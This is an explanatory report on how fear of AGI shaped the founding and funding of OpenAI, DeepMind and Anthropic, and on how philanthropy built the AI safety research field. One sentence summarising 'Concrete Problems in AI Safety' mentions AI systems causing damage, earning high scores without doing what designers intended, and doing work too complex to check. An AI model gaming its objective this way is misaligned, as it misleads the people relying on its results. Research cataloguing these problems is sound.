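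On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman made the same argument Vinge had made in 1993, but named a specific company. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

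A month later Altman suggested that five people should govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who was becoming effective altruism's largest donor. He said safety would be "a first-class requirement". He also had a letter in favour of regulation ready, but wanted to wait to release it until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied "Agree on all" on 24 June.

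People often trace OpenAI to a quarrel between Musk and Page at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley. Page described a future in which many kinds of intelligence competed and the best won, and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Musk later called the insult "the last straw". Metz and colleagues date the party to July 2015, after Musk had agreed to Altman's plan, in which case the argument can only have strengthened his resolve. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts the argument in 2013, early enough that it could have shaped Musk's thinking.

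DeepMind's ethics board held its first meeting on 14 August 2015, at SpaceX. Musk, who hosted the meeting and sat on the board, had agreed seven weeks earlier to help found a rival, OpenAI. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who also backed OpenAI, attended too. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because the two men had been his guests in good faith, listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross him".

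Altman and Musk spent the autumn discussing how to fund and control OpenAI. According to trial exhibits described in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Altman asked Musk in October to start with $100 million and proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A November draft required the directors' consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The nonprofit board that dismissed Altman in 2023 grew out of these plans. Musk suggested the name "Freemind", to contrast with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He expected the work to take time from SpaceX and Tesla, but wrote that if he really believed AI was the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief".

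Elon Musk thought announcing $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told his OpenAI co-founders to announce a commitment of $1 billion and said he would cover whatever nobody else provided. OpenAI later said he had donated less than $45 million.

DeepMind and OpenAI were competing for researchers before OpenAI launched. On the morning of 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits huge counteroffers, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students in Hinton's auction, promised to leave Google. OpenAI announced its launch that afternoon. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk had been "fixated" on Hassabis and once asked over dinner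 whether Hassabis was evil, according to AI Directory.

OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent a monopoly on AI by spreading it widely. Brockman explained in 2016 that many agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular writer in the rationalist community, had attacked this idea within a week of the launch. He argued that if AI can improve itself very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps whoever cares least about safety. When a correspondent sent Musk the essay, Sutskever privately conceded much of the point. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk agreed.

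### Did people who feared AGI start the race to build it?

In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, reprints the tweet and describes it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had been blaming Altman and his peers for humanity's coming end. The claim that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else may well have been a jibe, but the remark about OpenAI is better evidence because Altman helped found it.

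DeepMind's tie to the networks is documented and predates the company's success, but it is harder to show that the success depended on it. Hassabis did not get his ambition from the Summits. UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine* relates that he was already asking at Cambridge in 1994 what kind of program could be intelligent, and in 1997 he talked about building one that could beat the best human Go player. A friend from those years told Hodson that Hassabis chose his career in stages to prepare for AI. Mallaby says Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Legg was part of it, and he had worked for Goertzel and helped to popularise the term AGI, so the networks can be credited with some part in one founder's aims.

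Yudkowsky's introduction was probably replaceable, because Hassabis had spent a year trying to reach Thiel and was speaking at a conference that Thiel funded. Thiel's money was much harder to replace in 2010, when British investors had little appetite for such a project. Funding would have been easier to find after Hinton's result in 2012. The networks' help most likely let DeepMind start a few years earlier than it otherwise would have, so that it had a team in place when large companies began buying talent. Thiel, whose money made this possible, did not fear AGI and wanted it sooner. According to Gizmodo, he has since said in a lecture that the modern Antichrist would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

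Google's interest in AI did not depend on the existential-risk networks either. Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Google had a deep-learning group at work in 2011. Three years before OpenAI existed, three of the world's richest technology companies bid for Hinton's team, competing for AI researchers for ordinary commercial reasons.

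The case is much stronger for OpenAI. Altman and Musk put their fear in writing at the time, and that fear led Musk to supply the money and his famous name. Musk also had other motives. He had tried and failed to buy DeepMind, and Mallaby thinks he wanted nobody to build AI if he could not. Sutskever and Brockman might have founded some laboratory without him, but it is hard to see why it would have been a nonprofit with a billion-dollar pledge and a mission of keeping AGI from Google. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that Musk told the editor of *The Economist* in July 2026 that OpenAI had unintentionally sped up the race. By then he was running a competitor and had just lost his lawsuit, so he had reasons to disparage OpenAI, though the admission also reflects badly on him.

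Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, and rejects the idea that rivalry with China made a race within the United States almost impossible to stop. Much of the book, the reviewer notes, describes Altman and Musk starting one for reasons that seem unrelated to China. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best scientists into a single careful project. OpenAI's founding ended that hope, which was already faint because Facebook and Baidu had no intention of joining and few governments or companies would have trusted Google to run the project.

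The claim is therefore largely right about the contest between laboratories whose declared purpose was AGI, but wrong about the broader commercial contest over deep learning, which would have happened anyway. People from the networks helped fund DeepMind, the first of these laboratories, and people who had accepted the networks' warnings created OpenAI, the second, because they did not trust DeepMind. Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's account of why an extra competitor makes everyone less careful, but they concluded that leaving one laboratory without a serious competitor was more dangerous.

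## Grants, career advice and forums that built a research field, 2015–2022

In August 2015, four months before OpenAI's launch, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $1.2 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. Open Philanthropy, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025, got its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It first funded researchers to study the danger from AI, and less than two years later it was also funding OpenAI.

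### From malaria nets to AI

The philosophy students at Oxford and Cambridge who started effective altruism wanted people to give more and to choose better charities. Some followers practised "earning to give", which meant taking the best-paid job they could find and donating at least a tenth of their income. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the movement was known in its early years for malaria nets, deworming programmes and kidney donation.

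Effective altruists compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplied together, in that order, the three give the good that an extra dollar does:

good per dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per dollar).

Suppose donors spend $10 million a year on one problem and $10 billion on another. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10% on the first and by 0.01% on the second. If the problems are equally large and tractable, the extra money does a thousand times as much good on the first.

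AI scored very high on scale and neglectedness. Longtermist calculations made the scale enormous, and in 2015 hardly any philanthropists were paying attention to it. It scored lower on tractability because nobody knew what would help. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, admits that the early AI grants felt highly speculative and that the field lacked both talent and a clear strategy. He worked on global health at the time and doubted that AI was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. But because the test multiplies the three scores, a large enough score for scale can outweigh almost any doubt about tractability.

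By the same test, AI should fall in the ranking as its funding grows, unless the problem also becomes easier to work on. Coefficient Giving concluded in early 2025 that the problem had become easier, because more capable models made useful experiments possible.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute and did not recommend it to donors. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the same institute, by then called MIRI, $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

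Some critics think the change was only apparent. In an abstract reposted on a forum, Mollie Gleiberman argues that effective altruism always had two levels, with newcomers and the public hearing about global poverty while a core group pursued the agenda of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Some members were interested in AI early on, but Open Philanthropy publicly explained its largest AI grant and continued to spend most of its money on other causes.

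### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million, to be paid over three years. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed this partnership instead.

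Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from its partnership with OpenAI than from the work the money would pay for. It reasoned that if powerful AI came within twenty years, an organisation building such systems would probably have far more influence than one that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's original plan to distribute AI as widely as possible, but it thought OpenAI had since become willing to keep some technology private for safety.

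Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two most suitable organisations for such a partnership, and said it based this judgement largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They also shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant, so readers could discount the advice, but they had no independent opinion to use instead.

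The size of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI surprised people who followed AI safety. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that the money mattered little to OpenAI and that its real gain was the approval of a funder associated with safety.

OpenAI was already fifteen months old, so the grant cannot explain its founding. The grant may still have helped OpenAI succeed, and participants debated this in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. One participant, who had reread messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money and created its for-profit arm sooner. Another compared the research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a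 draw, with a 1% chance each time of producing a very impressive model. On those invented numbers, thirty more draws would add almost nothing for a laboratory that could already afford a thousand, but would raise the chance of success from 63% to 73% for one that could afford a hundred.

The grant probably mattered more than Hoffman supposed. OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding at its launch, but Musk, who had promised to cover any shortfall, gave less than $45 million in all.

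There is little public evidence of what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Open Philanthropy had said it would later ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. The most specific answer in the forum discussion was that he had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance.

### Paying for a field

Open Philanthropy also funded universities and small nonprofits, which by then had a practical research agenda. In 2016 Amodei, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and three co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five problems that engineers could study in ordinary machine learning systems. A system might do damage while carrying out its task, earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted, do work too complex for people to check, take dangerous actions while learning, or fail in situations unlike its training.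 Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace several of these problems back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but researchers could work on the new versions without believing in superintelligence. Open Philanthropy later gave $2.6 million for computing power to Steinhardt's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley.

A training programme now called MATS began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now admits 4–7% of applicants, in cohorts of around 100 several times a year.

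Open Philanthropy gave about $336 million to AI safety between 2017 and 2024, according to an analysis cited in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. That averaged $42 million a year and made up 12% of its total giving of $2.8 billion. In 2025 it made over 200 grants for technical AI safety alone, worth $157 million, compared with $46 million the year before. The 2025 sum was less than a sixth of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes that year. The technical safety figure excludes some AI grants. The funder gave about $1 million in January 2025 to ARENA, a course that trains alignment engineers, but counts that support as "capacity building", according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. Berger warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not grow much that year, because his staff also wanted to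 spend time creating new organisations.

### From student group to AI company

The careers charity 80,000 Hours, named after the approximate number of hours in a working life, judged jobs as the movement judged donations, by how much good they did. By this reasoning, a graduate who might once have gone into finance to earn money for malaria nets could now do more good by working directly on AI safety. Student groups introduced people to the idea, online forums gave them things to read and discuss, and courses such as ARENA taught them the engineering. Many AI safety jobs were at the companies building the most powerful systems.

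MATS provides the best count of where such people went, reporting that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger, who notes in the same letter that his wife works for MATS, says alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. The 80% figure does not show that MATS changed these people's careers, because a programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants can choose those who were likely to enter the field anyway. Its influence was probably greater in the early years, when there were few other ways into the field.

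AI companies became more attractive employers as they grew richer. Coefficient Giving now has trouble hiring because some of the people it wants think they could do about as much good on a company's safety team, where they might earn millions of dollars a year.

### What Ahmed and colleagues found

Shazeda Ahmed often met members of this community as a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and four colleagues at Princeton decided to study it in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was about to make it much richer. They began with the grants of his charity, the FTX Future Fund, she said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Their paper, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's way of deciding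 what counts as knowledge.

The paper interprets a community's practices and does not measure how common they are. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, presented the paper alongside a companion project in which the team studied alignment researchers' daily work.

Ahmed and colleagues studied four areas of activity in the AI safety community. The first was career advice and web forums, which recruit people and keep them in contact. The researchers' hypothetical example is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums. The second was forecasting, in which members assign dates and probabilities to the arrival of advanced AI. The third was research papers, many of which members posted online without peer review and quickly built on. The fourth was prize competitions,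 which offer money for work on questions that the community considers important.

The paper argues that these activities reinforce one another, and that members bring their ideas into public debate through their jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. Most of the members Ahmed's team noticed had studied computing, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books. The recipients of the money were more varied. Some computer science professors used FTX grants to take a semester off teaching and, Ahmed said, treated them like any other research money.

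This is a convincing account of how the field recruits people and spreads its ideas, but it does not establish whether those ideas are wrong, since a close-knit group with rich donors can still be right about a danger. Ahmed has since said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that the belief that AGI is coming attracts far more funding than work on the everyday harms of AI.

One reader from the community complained that the introduction described many activities without making the main finding clear. Others in the field had made similar criticisms. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety experts what mistakes their community had made. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the 17 interviewees named insularity, too much abstract reasoning, messages that backfired and neglect of policy.

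A different reply is that Ahmed's community is only part of the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that safety researchers have a wide range of motives, and objects to equating their work with preventing existential catastrophe. The point is fair, but it partly depends on definitions. If all research on making AI systems reliable counts as AI safety, the field will look broad even if its existential-risk wing is closed.

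### How separate are safety and ethics?

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. Many of them regard the safety community as a rival. Three recent studies measure how separate the two fields are.

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They labelled each paper by its keywords. About 45% contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9% both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

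The separation is real, but the fields also overlap a good deal. Just over half of these repeat authors had used terms from both. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the fields, because 58% of the shortest paths between them run through the best-connected 1% of authors. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general.

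*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety research, including work that companies and nonprofits had published themselves. A language model scored how far each paper discussed the other field and combined ideas from both. It classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field while barely engaging with it, 59 tried to connect the two and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to attack the other field.

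Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they give the lowest score to any paper that never mentions the other field. An engineer writing about a narrow technical problem may have no view of AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance, so the two groups often study similar problems without reading each other's papers.

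The largest study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (roughly 1,300), when it overtook ethics. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers. Part of that gap arises because the study defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups, and safety as research on controlling and securing highly capable systems. The growth figures are more informative.

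### A growing field and a small circle

Researchers in the field publish 1,300 papers a year at major conferences, and it has clearly grown beyond its founders. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Transformer reports that academics who used to dismiss alignment as a fringe subject now find that students ask for it. Well over half of the safety papers in Silva's count date from 2025, long after ChatGPT had made the subject popular, so Open Philanthropy cannot take credit for all of them. But it had paid for people and institutions that were ready when the interest came. It is hard to see who else, apart from the AI companies themselves, would have done so on that scale before 2022.

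The charge of insularity applies much more to the field's funding and social ties than to its published research. Christiano founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, and married a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer, the publication that reports these ties, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

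Members of this close-knit network say that its closeness saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, compares three months in AI to three years elsewhere, a pace that makes even the fastest conferences too slow. But speed also has drawbacks. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed reasons researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual places, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep rediscovering known methods.

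*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or adversarial test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is tiny, Navaie coded the papers alone, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself.

Dependence on a few donors is a more serious weakness, because a researcher who doubts the field's priorities may have to ask for money from the people who set them. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that an organisation that gets too much of its money from one funder may become accountable mainly to that funder. It added that it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget, but less comfortable with its share of other AI safety groups' budgets.

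## Investors: Anthropic, FTX and funds built on AI forecasts, 2021–2026

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the donors who paid for AI safety research, also bought shares in the AI company Anthropic. In January 2021 seven people left OpenAI to found the company, which makes the Claude models. They included Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy when it made its OpenAI grant, and his sister Daniela. That May, Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic. The other investors included Moskovitz, former Google head Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a charity concerned with the far future.

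### The first two rounds

Anthropic's founders wanted to study the dangers of the most capable models by building such models, which cost far more than AI safety donors were giving. They could probably have raised some of the money elsewhere, since Cohere, a similar start-up founded by former Google researchers, raised $40 million from venture capitalists that September. But investors who shared the founders' fears were less likely to press for quick revenue, which may have mattered as much as the amount they invested.

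The second round, in April 2022, was much larger. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist and the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the $580 million investment. About $500 million of it came from his companies, which made him Anthropic's biggest investor. Amodei later said he had seen warning signs, so he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and no board seat.

The split of the 2021 money is not public, but the existential-risk networks put in at most $704 million, the total of both rounds. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public. It kept about $117 billion more from its flotation in November 2026 and a private share sale alongside it.

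| Capital raised | Total | From the networks | Networks' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 round | $124 million | Not public | Not public |
| 2022 round | $580 million | At least $500 million | At least 86% |
| All money before the flotation | About $141 billion | At most $704 million | At most 0.5% |
| Including the flotation | About $258 billion | At most $704 million | At most 0.3% |

The last two rows leave out anything Tallinn and others may have invested in later rounds. They also understate how much of Anthropic the early investors bought, because shares were so cheap then. The shares FTX bought for $500 million still made up nearly 8% of the company in early 2024.

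### FTX's promises and its collapse

In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. The higher figure was about three times what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety between 2017 and 2024, although the Future Fund also supported work on pandemics and other causes. By September it had committed about $160 million.

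Two months later FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and found that much of the money was gone, because Bankman-Fried's trading firm had been using it. The Future Fund's staff resigned together on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably never pay many of the grants it had promised. Some groups that had already received money had to give it back. Effective Ventures, which housed several of effective altruism's main organisations, agreed to return about $27 million. In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

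For most of 2022, AI safety seemed set to have a second very large funder. After FTX collapsed, the field depended more than before on Moskovitz and Tuna.

The managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 to repay creditors. They received about $884 million in March and about $450 million more by June. The total, about $1.3 billion, was 2.7 times what FTX had paid. An investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's government was the largest buyer in the first sale.

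The price was $30 a share, or $3 after adjusting for Anthropic's later ten-for-one split. The stock closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026, nearly thirty times as much. At that price, FTX's old stake would be worth about $40 billion, around five times the sum missing from customers' accounts when the exchange failed. Bankman-Fried could not have used the shares to save FTX in 2022, because customers wanted their money within days and Anthropic stock had no public market.

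### Amazon, Google and the stock market

Anthropic quickly replaced its richest backer. Google invested about $300 million around the time of FTX's collapse, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023 and another $4 billion the following year. Conventional investors followed, with Lightspeed Venture Partners leading a $3.5 billion round in March 2025 that valued the company at $61.5 billion. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The networks' money was probably important for Anthropic's first two years, but after that, companies with no particular fear of extinction were willing to fund the company entirely.

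Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, which rose to about $93.5 billion after the banks took up extra shares. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell back within two days. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the company's value at about $1.1 trillion, while Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives $1.5 trillion. The higher figure also counts shares that staff and others have a right to but do not yet own.

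Amazon and Google have gained the most, with stakes worth about $316 billion between them. The seven founders together hold about $142 billion. Neither Amazon nor Google can vote on general matters, but Anthropic buys much of its computing power from its investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that the company has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Zinner finds no sign that a supplier has used its contracts to put pressure on Anthropic, but a board that wanted to slow down for safety reasons would still have to meet these spending commitments.

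### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders expected this kind of pressure. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

The trust holds a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote, which fills the other three seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both arrangements. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board, so shareholders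 cannot ordinarily vote a trustee in or out.

The first trustees came largely from the networks. They included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Zach Robinson, who went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism. More recent trustees have other backgrounds. They include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026). The directors who hold the trust's board seats are mostly business leaders, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Mowshowitz, a member of the rationalist community, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

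The extent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over Anthropic is disputed. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers for the company explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which they called a "failsafe" to protect investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (AI Lab Watch) objected that Anthropic had not published the details, and so had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, LessWrong, 2026) found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in early October.

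The flotation changed who could overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can do so if the employees side with them, but Amazon, Google and the public cannot do so by themselves. The trust therefore protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors fairly well, but it would be a weak check if the founders and staff changed their minds.

A smaller episode also suggests caution. One of the directors elected by the trust resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October the trustees had not filled the seat. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break most ties. For those five months the trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board but did not have one, though the trustees could have restored it at any time.

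Nobody has yet seen the trust oppose the company on something expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that "the real test" would come when public benefit became costly. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), which carries the interview, also reports that experts say Anthropic has wide freedom in how it measures its benefit to society.

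### Pledges to give the money away

All seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic shares. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the pledges are not legally binding. The company has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total on the broadest count, into a new public benefit fund. These shares were worth about $75 billion at the 20 November price.

Employees also have a great deal to give. Their options and shares were worth nearly $250 billion at the offer price, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), and the company had only about 5,300 staff at the end of September. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their donations.

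What could this add to AI safety funding? Take the founders alone. Suppose that they keep their pledges, that 5% of the pledged money goes out each year and that a tenth of those donations go to AI safety. Then

$142 billion × 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ $570 million a year.

Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025. The founders would add more than three and a half times that amount, and they could match the $157 million by directing less than 3% of their yearly giving to the field.

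The 5% and the 10% are assumptions, and the $142 billion is a paper value. If the share price halved, so would the value of the donations. The founders also could not sell such large holdings quickly without driving the price down. So far each has sold about $280 million of stock in the flotation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that Amodei had moved 4.6 million shares into charitable accounts. The shares were worth about $410 million on 20 November, and he still controls their votes.

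Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to produce a surge of philanthropy. To prepare for new donors, it expanded the team that works with outside donors from two people to ten in 2025.

### Investors who are also donors

Critics see a conflict of interest because the people who fund much of the research on whether AI companies are safe have owned part of Anthropic. A researcher who depends on their grants may hesitate to criticise Anthropic, and a policy group may prefer rules that the company can easily meet. Anthropic's own spending on elections makes the worry about rules more pressing.

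Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, married Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei's holdings include about 264,500 of Karnofsky's options and stock units, which would be worth up to $24 million at the November price.

The investors reply that they bought shares to gain influence over safety, and that otherwise people who cared less about it would have invested instead. Tallinn has defended his investments in AI companies in this way, but with some doubts. In 2023 he said that it was good to have a company focused on safety but that founding another laboratory was also "proliferation". His record gives the defence some support. He was donating to AI safety for years before Anthropic existed, so his fear of AI cannot have come from owning its shares. In March 2023 he also signed an open letter asking every laboratory, including Anthropic, to pause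 work on the most powerful systems.

The networks had a voice on Anthropic's board through Luke Muehlhauser, who directed grants at Open Philanthropy and was a board member until 2024. It is as hard for outsiders to tell whether he changed any decision as it was with Karnofsky at OpenAI.

The claim that others would have replaced these investors was true by 2023, because Google and Amazon were competing to invest. But money that was so easy to replace is unlikely to have bought much influence. The argument that it did is strongest for 2021, when fewer investors were willing and the founders were still deciding how to govern the company.

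Moskovitz has gone further than most to remove the conflict. He reportedly moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle so that he would not profit from them. This addresses the suspicion of personal greed, but the charities still have an interest in Anthropic's success, because a higher share price would mean more money for the causes he supports. Any group that comes to rely on the founders' pledges will have the same interest. Based on the figures above, a modest fraction of those pledges could soon exceed every other source of AI safety grants.

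### A forecast turned into a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner was a member of the Future Fund's small staff. He had been an early convert to effective altruism, according to *His Wedding Guests Were Arriving* (Jin, Rudegeair and colleagues, 2026). After FTX collapsed, he worked on AI safety at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence could follow soon after. The next month he launched a hedge fund with the same name, though he had never managed money professionally.

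The early backers of Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The trading firm Jane Street invested later. These investors mostly wanted a good return, and for two years they got one. The fund bought shares in companies that supply data centres, such as the chip maker SK Hynix and the computing firm CoreWeave, and bet against software companies whose products AI might replace. Its assets reached $45 billion in July 2026 (Son, 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*).

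Much of that growth depended on borrowing. Son reports leverage of up to 400%. When chip stocks fell that month, lenders demanded cash, and Aschenbrenner had to sell his public holdings to the rival firm Citadel at a discount. The fund lost 67% in July. If 400% leverage means that the fund held four dollars of shares for each dollar of its investors' money, a fall of about 17% in those shares would cause a loss of that size. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, estimates the loss at $30 billion, and other estimates run to $35 billion.

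Even so, the fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. This is consistent with the 439% gain before the crash that the blogger Varun (2026) gives in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*. An investor with $100 in January would have had $539 by the end of June, and about $189 after a 65% loss over the third quarter. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June would have had $35 left.

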